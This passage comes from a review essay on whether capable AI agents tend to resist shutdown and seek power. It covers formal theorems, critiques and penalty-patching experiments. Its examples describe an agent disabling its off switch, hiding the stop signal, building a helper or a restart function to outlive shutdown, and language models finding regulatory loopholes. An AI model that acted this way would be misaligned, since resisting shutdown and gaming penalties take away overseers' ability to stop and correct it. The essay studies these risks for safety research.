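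This is a fair reply to the old picture of a machine that takes a one-line instruction literally, but it is weak evidence about how a model will act. A model that describes the right action in a conversation may still do something else when acting under pressure on a task it has trained for. Thorstad's more important point is about the burden of proof. The inequality shows that staying on has some value to many agents, but anyone arguing that this leads to catastrophe must also say what else those agents value.

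*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds the same gap in the usual verbal argument for shutdown resistance. That argument starts from the premise that self-preservation is useful and treats avoiding shutdown as a special case. According to the paper, it needs substantial further assumptions to show that shutting down advanced systems would be catastrophically difficult.

A related objection is to the arguments' model of an agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that biological intelligence is organised differently, and that humans and other evolved agents do not have a single utility function. If artificial agents turn out to be similar, one goal may limit what they do in pursuit of another, as Thorstad's goals do when he declines to rob a bank. But having many goals helps only if some of them give the agent a reason to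 accept being stopped. An agent that delivers parcels and also reports potholes can do neither once it is off, so its second goal adds to *V*.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Goal-content integrity, also on Bostrom's list, matters especially for repair because an agent that protects its final goal will resist retraining meant to correct that goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. An agent is means-irrational when it fails to take a required means to a goal it has, and an agent that gives up its goal does not fail in this way.

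Suppose that after the fifth parcel the delivery agent can rewrite itself to water plants instead. If it does, five parcels stay in the depot. The agent had missed no delivery before the change, and leaving the parcels there afterwards is no failure by its own standard, because delivering them is no longer its goal. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem, since there seems to be no moment at which the agent has acted irrationally. They can grant that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely and still claim that an agent may drop the goal without being irrational.

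But an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself still has its old goal. The delivery agent compares its options by the number of parcels each will deliver. Rewriting itself leads to five deliveries and carrying on leads to as many as ten, so it carries on. This is true whether or not anyone would call the other choice irrational. It describes how an agent of this type selects actions, which is what the people who have to retrain it need to know.

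In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter suspected that the dispute was only about the word "goal". The commenter was worried about systems that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and saw no reason for the paper to change what we expect of them. That seems right for agents that care about what happens later, including after their own goals have changed. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him willing to kill, because he would foresee the killings. The paper is more useful against the assumption that any sufficiently rational system *must* defend its goals. An agent that cares only about its next delivery can be rational even though it has no reason to care what it will pursue tomorrow.

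### More resources rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin disputes the claim that extra resources are useful for nearly any goal, which looks like the safest part of the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and Sharadin asks what "promotes" means.

On one natural view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Doing nothing fails as that baseline when it is itself the best way to succeed, as for a job applicant who will get the post provided that he does not pester anyone. Sharadin argues that other fixed baselines run into similar trouble. He instead treats every such claim as a comparison between two actions, so that doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal.

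The solution makes some frightening claims less worrying. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has more reason to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison, but he will hardly ever face that choice. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none likewise promotes almost any goal, but an agent that can get a moderate amount will rarely have to choose between extreme amounts and none. The dangerous claim is that acquiring extreme amounts *rather than moderate ones* promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin says this is false. If Brett wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no better than one dollar.

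He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit that goal better. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain it counts brings the world closer to the goal, but owning more does not, unless owning things is part of the goal. The thesis fares even worse on this view. But the view leaves out much of what we ordinarily call a means, and its defenders usually combine it with some version of the probability view.

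Sharadin is right to demand a comparison, but the expected-value argument already makes one, between the agent's two options of disabling the switch and leaving it alone. His objection is therefore stronger against claims about resources than against claims about shutdown. The gum example is also easier to answer than it looks, because "right now" gives the goal a very short horizon. Someone who wanted a reliable supply of gum for the next century would have more use for the million dollars.

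Sharadin expects this reply and discusses open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Even for these goals, he distinguishes *having* vast resources from *trying to get* them. Trying is difficult and can fail disastrously, he says, so an agent might calculate more digits by settling for fewer resources. This is the strongest part of his case. It also points to the most important assumption in Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that the agent can gather resources through "cheap lunches" it knows in advance will succeed. The more capable an agent is compared with anyone who might resist it, the more likely its attempts to get resources are to succeed. Sharadin's point is therefore more reassuring about agents of roughly human ability than about the superintelligent ones Bostrom had in mind.

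His other reply is that nobody has shown open-ended goals to be common among possible goals. Several researchers have tried to settle such questions by proving theorems about what most goals favour, while Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, asks what follows if an agent's desires are chosen at random. Developers, however, don't choose goals at random but train systems for work that people will pay for, and "increase sales" is open-ended, unlike "buy a stick of gum".

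## Theorems that count the goals favouring power

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues study which actions most goals favour. They hold an environment fixed, vary the reward, and count how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

### A formula for power

By power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a reward function *R*, the optimal value *V\*ᴿ*(*s*, *γ*) is the largest discounted total that an agent can expect from state *s*. Averaging this value over many reward functions roughly measures how good it is to be in *s* when the goal is unknown. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to the average:

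POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average over *R* of [*V\*ᴿ*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − *γ*)/*γ* turns the total into something like a reward per step, which keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose that a delivery robot has finished its rounds. It can switch itself off for good, or drive to a crossroads and then park for good at the depot, the station or the harbour. Let the reward for each state, including the off state, be an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off collects the same reward *r* at every step, so its discounted future total is *rγ*/(1 − *γ*). Multiplying by the factor (1 − *γ*)/*γ* in the definition of POWER turns this back into *r*, which is 1/2 on average, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. At the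 crossroads the robot can choose the parking place with the highest of three rewards, which is 3/4 on average, so the crossroads has a POWER of 3/4.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only reward functions that favour being off, the off state has more POWER than any other. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that would hold whichever goals they started from.

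### Swapping the rewards

The theorems consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, whatever the original rewards were, at least as many shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose the robot's four end states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot is so patient that only the end state matters. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The robot switches itself off only if the off state has reward 4. The other three rewards can then be arranged in six ways, so six orders favour shutdown and 18 favour driving to the crossroads.

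Swapping rewards shows why the ratio holds. In any order where the off state has the 4, exchanging its reward with the depot's makes the robot prefer the depot. Exchanging it with the station's or the harbour's instead gives two more orders that favour staying on. No two exchanges produce the same order, so each of the six orders that favour shutdown corresponds to three that don't. The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so it works for any four different rewards.

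According to one general theorem, at least as many goals favour one action as favour another if the first action's possible futures include a relabelled copy of everything the second offers, provided that the agent can reach those futures only by choosing between the two actions now. This holds for every discount factor, but real environments rarely have the symmetry it requires. Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, and it depends only on where an agent can end up. It implies that these agents tend to avoid any single inescapable state when they could end up in several others.

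Many models represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while other moves leave thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour avoiding the ghost, although most of them look nothing like the real score.

The theorem isn't specific to shutdown, though. The robot also ends up at the harbour in only six of the 24 orders. Shutdown does badly in the count because the first move towards it leads to no other end state, while the other first move leads to three.

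The agent's horizon also matters. With *γ* = 0, the robot ignores the three parking places beyond the crossroads and compares only the reward for the off state with the reward for the crossroads. If both rewards come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be higher.

A path with more power can be optimal for fewer goals, so the result does not simply follow from defining power as the ability to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues give an example. In a small environment with random rewards, one path has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The first path keeps more end states within reach, but it is a detour for an agent whose best end state lies on the other path.

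The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. The authors conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking in their sense takes power away from anyone else.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner soon had doubts about applying such results to trained systems. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that an agent trained with a reward may not learn to optimise it. If so, counting the reward functions that favour an action doesn't directly predict what a trained system will do.

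In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) conceded that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They replaced optimality with a weaker condition they call retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its inputs, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

For instance, suppose the robot is unreliable and reaches its best end state only 70% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. It ends up off 70% of the time in six of the orders and 10% of the time in the other 18. The average is 25%, the same as for the perfect robot. But the theorem doesn't apply to a robot that always switches itself off after its rounds, whatever the rewards, because that robot is not retargetable. Whether the theorem applies to a trained system therefore depends on whether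 training could just as easily have directed the system towards other outcomes.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to include training in the calculation. They separate the states that an agent visited during training from those it did not. A reward function is compatible with training if the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal under that function. In CoinRun, for example, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are both compatible. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that it is equally likely to learn any compatible reward function.

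They then place the agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Swapping rewards among those states doesn't change how well a reward function fits the training, so each swap produces another compatible function that the agent was equally likely to learn.

The proof follows the parking example, except that the agent now receives the shutdown reward only once, while it can receive the reward of a revisitable state repeatedly. A revisitable state counts if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of any such state, and swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal. With *n* such states, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 compatible reward functions make the agent avoid shutdown, which is three quarters for *n* = 3 and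 nine tenths for *n* = 9. Raising the discount factor can bring more states into the count.

The result is stronger than these fractions suggest because the model rewards shutdown only once. With *γ* = 0.9, an agent that can go straight to some state and stay there collects ten times that state's reward in discounted terms, so the reward for shutdown must be at least ten times that state's reward for the agent to choose it. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps collecting the off state's reward, so shutdown doesn't have this disadvantage.

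*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. They will probably walk away, even if they have never seen an albino snake, because they have learned about theft and about snakes. If training placed no constraint on behaviour in new situations, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with every further option. Training does constrain how current AI systems behave in new situations.

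This is a good reason to distrust the fractions, and Krakovna and Kramar want later work to relax the assumption. The CoinRun agents also support the objection, because they mostly settled on the same wrong goal instead of spreading across all the goals that fitted their training. But agents can generalise in an orderly way and still resist shutdown, so dropping the assumption of equal likelihood leaves the probability of shutdown resistance undetermined. The theorem would also stop applying if developers included enough shutdown requests in training, because such situations would no longer be new to the agent.

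### Dreamland

Thorstad has a more basic objection, to the counting itself. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

Suppose Dreamland has five states and the robot still has its three parking places. The highest reward is now equally likely to fall on any of eight end states, so it falls in Dreamland in 5/8 of the orders, or 25,200 out of 40,320. Before the change, it fell on shutdown in 1/4 of the orders. The robot has gone from usually avoiding shutdown to usually choosing something just as harmless, only because a modeller divided one state into five.

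Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two replies, both with problems. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy solution to the problem. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the five states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, but points out that defenders who use it give up the style of argument that produced the original result.

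The second reply seems right. If the five dream states always share one reward, the fraction of orders that favour them falls back to 1/4. But the depot, the station and the harbour may not differ in any way that matters to the robot either. If its reward depends only on whether it is on or off, there are only two outcomes, and each is best in half the orders. The figure of 18 out of 24 therefore depends partly on how the modeller chose to separate the outcomes.

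Dreamland would still be a poor safety measure, because a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels would have none to deliver there, however many other things it could do.

Defenders could also answer that Thorstad's robot faces an unusual choice, because the parking places and Dreamland exclude each other. A machine can normally stay on now and still switch itself off later, but it cannot undo a shutdown. If waiting does not reduce the reward, staying on is then at least as good as shutdown for *every* reward function, regardless of the number of states on each side.

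### Options that contain other options

Tarsney (2025) develops this kind of argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He thinks critics such as Thorstad and Gallow exposed a gap in the formal arguments, but that the idea behind them is still partly right. He drops per-step rewards and considers an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney admits is a substantive assumption.

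He models ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely they are to be drawn, every region of possible utilities must have some chance of being drawn, and the agent must almost surely care about something. He then compares three ways option X could give an agent more power than option Y. Each concerns the "lotteries" (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about after choosing an option.

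| Sense of "more power" | What X offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that Y offers, and at least one more | Chooses X more often than Y |
| Interiority | Every lottery that Y offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | Almost surely chooses X |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more | Chooses X at least as often as Y |

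The second result is the strongest. An agent that cares about anything wants to shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and X always allows such a shift. The agent will therefore accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in order to get X.

Permuted inclusion is closest to the counting arguments, and it gives the weakest result. Suppose that Y leads to outcome A for certain, while X lets the agent choose between B and a coin toss between A and B. X offers more lotteries, but an agent that prefers A chooses Y, and an agent that prefers B chooses X and then B. X has no advantage, because extra options help only if some goal makes them worth choosing, and neither agent needs the coin toss.

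Tarsney applies inclusion to survival. A destroyed agent has no further influence, so only one lottery is available to it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival includes every option that destruction offers. The argument for free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

In practice, the outcomes available from one option seldom include all those available from another, because most choices rule something out. For example, if the delivery agent gives up half a delivery to disable its switch, it can no longer reach the outcome in which it leaves the switch alone, nobody presses it and it loses no time.

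Tarsney accepts this limit. He concludes that an agent's options cannot all be ranked by power without information about its goals, so the convergence thesis may predict less than its supporters hope. He argues that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible, because if one option puts almost every outcome within reach, another option can add little. The thesis is less informative about the systems that developers have to correct today, which are nowhere near that position.

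### What random desires do favour

Random desires don't favour every goal on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent with random desires leans towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and having more choices later. He does not find that power as such is a convergent goal.

His first bias is easy to reproduce with three options: A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. Each outcome gets a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss beats A half the time and B half the time, but it is the best of the three only 29% of the time, against 35% each for A and B. The coin toss averages two random values, and an average is very high less often than a single value is, so the coin toss is less likely to beat several options at once.

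A tendency of this size is far from implying a takeover. Thorstad, discussing Gallow, observes that an agent that likes to keep its options open might want people around, because without them it would have fewer agents to interact with.

Gallow's milder conclusions and Turner and colleagues' theorem are easier to reconcile than they look, because the result depends largely on what one counts. In the parking example, shutdown ranks above any given parking place in 12 of the 24 orders, so comparing two complete plans, such as "switch off" and "drive to the crossroads and then the harbour", shows no bias. A bias towards driving to the crossroads appears when we compare only first moves, because three of the four plans start that way. An operator standing next to the switch cares about the first move, whichever plan it belongs to.

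### One agent with one goal

A developer deals with a particular agent, and Thorstad argues that the developer can learn little about it from facts about shuffled rewards. In his example, he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If blackmailing and murdering her are added as options, three quarters of the shuffled versions favour a crime, but the addition has practically no effect on what he will do.

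Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that people may be more likely to specify some of the shuffled rewards than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. But Turner and colleagues also suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Thorstad expects intelligent agents to learn enough about morality in training to end up with acceptable goals. He is right that the theorem can't be used to predict behaviour without an account of how training selects goals. His own expectation also needs such an account, and counting goals can't provide it.

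Where the theorems do apply, a developer who wants to remove shutdown resistance would have to select one of the less common goals. As with the delivery agent, there is no faulty part to delete. In the parking example, the robots that drive to the crossroads differ from those that switch themselves off only in where the highest reward lies.

A less common goal can still be easy to select. With 999 end states besides shutdown, only one in a thousand orderings of the rewards puts shutdown highest, but a programmer who writes the reward by hand can do this in one line of code. The robot will then switch itself off at the first opportunity, so it will be safe but useless. People want a robot that works until someone asks it to stop and doesn't try to influence whether they ask. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that this behaviour is hard to combine with ordinary preferences.

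Selection is also less direct when a goal comes from training. Developers choose the tasks and rewards, but more than one goal can fit both, as CoinRun showed.

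## Why blocking one behaviour brings out a similar one

Developers who saw the delivery agent disable its switch would probably start by penalising that behaviour rather than looking for a different goal. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that such a penalty often won't help for long. If designers block the option a system considers best, the best one left is likely to be something very similar that the block doesn't cover.

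His example is an AI whose final goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and then to researching a new drug that the penalties don't cover. The programmers penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they penalise that too, it considers paying humans to do it, and later running an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it, and then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

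In each round, the system maximises a utility function *U*ᵢ, whose best available option is *X*ᵢ. The programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ to block *X*ᵢ, and the best option under the new function *U*ᵢ₊₁ may be harmless. Then the system becomes able to consider more options, and the best is now *X*ᵢ₊₁, which is very like *X*ᵢ but just outside what *P*ᵢ penalises. Until then, a patch that works looks the same as one the system has not yet found a way round.

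The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must search, choosing options by their consequences or by some other criterion that options similar to a blocked one can also meet. Second, the domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having listed all those similar options. In noughts and crosses, we can be sure that a ban on the centre square leaves no substitute, because we can check the other eight squares and see that none of them works like the centre. Third, the system must lack an exact definition of what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its makers can define a win exactly.

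Some real cases come from games whose designers kept changing the rules. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules kept part of each fleet out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers then made the swap slower. According to Lenat, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and under one of them Eurisko's fleet sank its own damaged ships so that they would not make it less agile. Both tricks removed damaged ships from among the sound ones.

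*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour, describes a more recent case. In a game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the plain and penalised leaving it. The hiders later learned a new exploit, though not one very similar to running away. They pushed ramps through the boundary wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

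Simple patches sometimes work, too. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that played *Pokémon Red* and received rewards for screens it hadn't seen before. It stood in the first town watching the animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly new screens. Its developer raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent began exploring the map. This change removed the reward for watching any of the animations, whereas a penalty for looking at flowers would have left the reward for watching the water.

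### Patching the delivery agent

In the ten-parcel job, the delivery agent expects 9 deliveries if it leaves the switch alone and 9.5 if it disables it. If the developers deduct 1 from its reward for disabling the switch, the value of that option falls to 8.5, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

But the agent has other ways to finish the round. It can cover the receiver so that the operator's stop signal doesn't reach the switch, which uses up time worth 0.6 of a delivery. It can also use time worth 0.7 of a delivery to build a helper that carries on if the operator stops the agent (assuming that the agent's goal counts every parcel that arrives, whoever brings it). The table shows the expected totals as the developers add a penalty of 1 for each trick in turn. The agent always chooses the option with the highest total in the column.

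| Option | No penalties | Penalty on disabling | Penalties on disabling and hiding | Penalties on all three | 100 parcels, penalties on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 9 | 9 | 9 | **9** | 90 |
| Disable the switch | **9.5** | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | **98.5** |
| Hide the signal | 9.4 | **9.4** | 8.4 | 8.4 | 98.4 |
| Build a helper | 9.3 | 9.3 | **9.3** | 8.3 | 98.3 |

Each patch stops the behaviour it targets, but the third ends the sequence only because the example contains no fourth trick. Any unpenalised way of securing the whole round at a loss of less than one parcel would beat leaving the switch alone.

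With 100 parcels and the same costs, the gain exceeds the fixed penalty, so the agent goes back to disabling the switch, which was the first behaviour the developers patched.

Shortening the job has a broader effect than any of the penalties. With two parcels left, avoiding a shutdown saves only 0.4 of a delivery, so the agent passes up all three tricks even without penalties. It also passes up any other trick that would lose it more than 0.4 of a delivery, including tricks nobody has thought of, but it would still use one that loses less.

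### Penalties and prohibitions

An agent will still take a penalised action if the gain exceeds the penalty, whereas a prohibition removes the option regardless of the gain. If the developers forbid disabling the switch, the ban holds for 100 parcels as well as for ten. The agent then hides the signal instead, which yields 99.4. A prohibition therefore still works when the incentive grows, but it has the same gaps in coverage as a penalty.

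Prohibitions are also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving over a kerb might have a tiny chance of jolting the switch and breaking it. If the developers forbid any such risk, the agent can't leave the depot, so they have to allow a small probability of breakage, which the agent may find ways to use. For deep learning in general, *Position* (2025) recommends constraints over fixed penalties. A constraint states a limit that the trained system must meet, so the designers don't have to guess how heavy a penalty would achieve it, though they must still decide what to limit.

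Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, in Arbital's entry on patch resistance, uses penalties so large that they work almost like prohibitions. Programmers write a shutdown function into an AI's code. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function because it achieves more by staying on. The programmers deduct a million points for deleting the function or preventing it from operating, so the AI writes another function that restarts the AI after a shutdown. When they also deduct a million points for continuing to run after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to pursue its goals while it is off. Even a billion-point penalty would not have prevented the restart function or the separate agent, because neither broke the rules in force when the AI created it.

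### Where patch resistance comes from

Arbital traces most alleged cases of patch resistance to one of two sources. The first is a convergent instrumental goal, as in the shutdown sequence, where blocking one way of staying on does not remove the AI's reason for staying on.

The other source is the complexity of human values, which causes the trouble in the story about happiness. "Poisonous" is a single word, but a chemist would need an extremely complicated description to specify all the poisonous molecules. Yudkowsky thinks "make people happy, but not in a bad way" is similar. The instruction sounds simple because human minds already sort good ways of making people happy from bad ones. Programmers who exclude bad ways one at a time are trying to reproduce that sorting.

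These sources need different fixes. Shortening an AI's planning horizon weakens its reason to resist shutdown, but an AI that plans only five minutes ahead might still give people heroin to make them happy. Defining happiness correctly would rule out the heroin, but the AI would still have a reason to avoid shutdown so that it could keep promoting happiness.

An episode from the history of AI suggests that a seemingly endless series of patches can end. Researchers once tried to capture everyday reasoning in logical rules, such as that an alarm suggests a burglar, an earthquake can set off an alarm, and an alarm during an earthquake does not suggest a burglar. They needed more and more special cases because the logic was a poor fit for the problem. Causal models later represented the same reasoning compactly, with probabilities. According to Arbital, human values probably lack a similarly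 simple structure, because they have many independent parts and getting one right does not fix the others. A simple solution may be more likely for shutdown resistance, since the tricks in the delivery example all stem from the same expected loss of one parcel.

### Christiano's and Armstrong's replies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, agreed with most of the argument but took it as a reason to reject any design that maximises an objective subject to ad hoc exclusions. He thought people were unlikely ever to build such a system, because it "looks totally doomed". If nobody can write down what we want, he argued, we need a system that doesn't maximise anything we have written down. Yudkowsky suspected that their underlying disagreement was about whether advanced agents will search a rich set of options for the best one. Christiano favoured agents that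 do what their overseer would approve of, but Yudkowsky expected that these would also end up searching this way once somebody worked out the design.

Christiano's reply leaves the argument intact for systems that do maximise. His forecast about what people would build now looks too optimistic, though he was mainly thinking of goals that programmers define explicitly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that keeps a list of penalties for reward models, which learn to score text as people would. A judge checks single responses against each penalty. The model that maintains the list has instructions to keep it short and to reject any new penalty that overlaps an old one, so that no behaviour incurs several penalties. This is sensible, but a penalty for a behaviour very similar to one already on the list is likely to look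 like a duplicate, so the model may reject it.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI system could generalise from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. The robot could instead treat the growing list of patches as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any place and any light. Armstrong hoped that a system with enough patches might infer restrictions its designers never mentioned.

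However, several patterns can fit the same patches. From penalties for disabling the switch, hiding the signal and building a helper, the delivery agent could infer either that it should let the operator stop it or that it should avoid whatever the operator can detect. Both rules are short and fit all three penalties. Armstrong himself worried that a system might learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches. He is surely right about vases, though, because "don't break vases" is a far simpler rule than a list of colours, and a system that favours simple rules would find it quickly.

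### Language models looking for loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model going through many rounds of patching and evasion. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations that authorities had later amended to close loopholes, and removed those amendments to see whether a model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 had planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes to invented worlds.

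The model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the scoring and wrote plans for getting a high score, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, worked out each plan's outcome and scored it. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the researchers' system wrote a patch against it and added that to the next prompt. Plans that violated a patch earned nothing, while compliant plans earned more if they beat the best score so far. Each rule system had ten rounds of six plans, and Qwen trained on the results throughout.

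On the real regulations, the model's plans after training matched 61.25% of the amendments that the authorities eventually made. The same model matched only 42.81% when it was given the growing list of patches but not trained. But the untrained model matched 53.75% when it wrote 60 plans with no patches added along the way, so most of the loopholes turned up without patching. In the invented worlds, this simple method did better than training, by 60.6% to 52.1%. Some of the historical loopholes may also have appeared in the model's original training text.

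Longer runs give better evidence about patching. Liu and colleagues trained the model for 100 rounds on five of the regulations. It found 64 loopholes in the drug patent regulation, while the list of patches grew to 58, and 65 in the airline ticket regulation. Scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing, and later plans often used the same underlying trick in wording that complied with the patches. The researchers attribute this to patches that addressed a loophole's visible form but missed its mechanism. The patches do seem to have hindered the model eventually, since no plan passed in the final round in four of the five cases.

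The order of the patches in the drug-patent run also resembles the history of US law. Brand-name drugmakers could once use several 30-month delays to hold up a cheaper rival. The model's earliest patches closed this loophole, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones restricted payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches covered switching patients to slightly altered products, which bills before Congress would restrict but no law yet does. Liu and colleagues describe this order as a tendency that other runs may not follow.

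The researchers varied the penalties by multiplying every negative item in the scoring, such as the 100 points lost for a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the normal size, the model still found most of the historical ones. One explanation is that these penalties apply to outcomes such as suspension, which a good loophole avoids. A loophole also counts as found if a single plan uses it, so penalties could have made loopholes much rarer without reducing how many were counted. In three of the rule systems, the researchers also tried common ways of restraining training. The most effective was making the model's output less random, which made the plans less varied and so cut the share of amendments matched from 70% to 57%.

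The experiment shows that a model can find neighbouring strategies when training rewards it for finding them. That reward meets Yudkowsky's first precondition by design, so the result doesn't show how often a model trained for ordinary work would search for such strategies. The result does bear on Armstrong's proposal, because the model was given the full list of patches and kept finding exceptions, since it was rewarded for complying with their wording. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review its own loopholes, it classified only 37% as exploitative. The researchers add that their failed defences show only that standard restraints on training were insufficient in this setting.

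### Penalising actions that a program can check

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, report better results from penalties. They want agents that make phone calls or handle customer complaints to obey rules such as not calling outside business hours. (Li works at Pine AI, which makes an agent of this kind, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction.) Their method rewards the agent for completing its task and separately penalises each action that a simple program recognises as a violation.

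They tested it on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where the violations were destructive commands such as deleting a database. A small model, Qwen3-4B, committed 3.71 violations per attempt after ordinary training and 0.66 after training with the penalty. It also took about 13 productive actions per attempt with the penalty, compared with about 4 without it, so it had not become passive. But it completed only 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent that nearly always fails loses little by giving up a shortcut, so this test can't show what happens when shortcuts help the agent succeed. On simpler tasks the researchers devised themselves, violations fell almost to zero while success stayed high.

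The program also counts only the violations it recognises. If the model had learned to do the same damage with a command that the program missed, the count would have fallen just as far. Li and Shi's partial answer is to penalise specific actions that a machine can check and to choose targets that are hard to game.

Their rules, which they call "outcome-neutral", are also easier to enforce than a rule against avoiding shutdown, because an agent can complete its task whether or not it obeys them. An agent that gives up ringing at midnight can ring at nine instead. But if the delivery agent stops disabling its switch, it loses half a delivery on average, so it has a reason to look for a substitute.

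Li and Shi warn that penalties can also stop an agent from acting at all. In a theorem-proving test, they trained a larger model with a penalty for faulty proof steps and no reward for finished proofs. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the surest way to avoid a faulty step is to attempt no steps. They therefore advise developers to keep rewarding the outcome, reward the compliant action as well as penalising the forbidden one, and include a few demonstrations of compliance for the agent to build on.

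Penalties helped least in simulated airline customer service, where success depends on what a particular customer wants and is entitled to. General rules such as confirming before acting made the agent avoid risky actions altogether, so it stopped being useful. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this but never did better than rewarding the outcome alone. A program can check whether a fare permits changes, but it can't determine which permitted change the customer is asking for. In another customer-service test, the researchers based the penalty on the model's own judgement. The model caught every violation but also flagged some acceptable actions, and it barely improved, even though a fixed rule had worked in the same test.

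## Goodhart's law and the measurement of power-seeking

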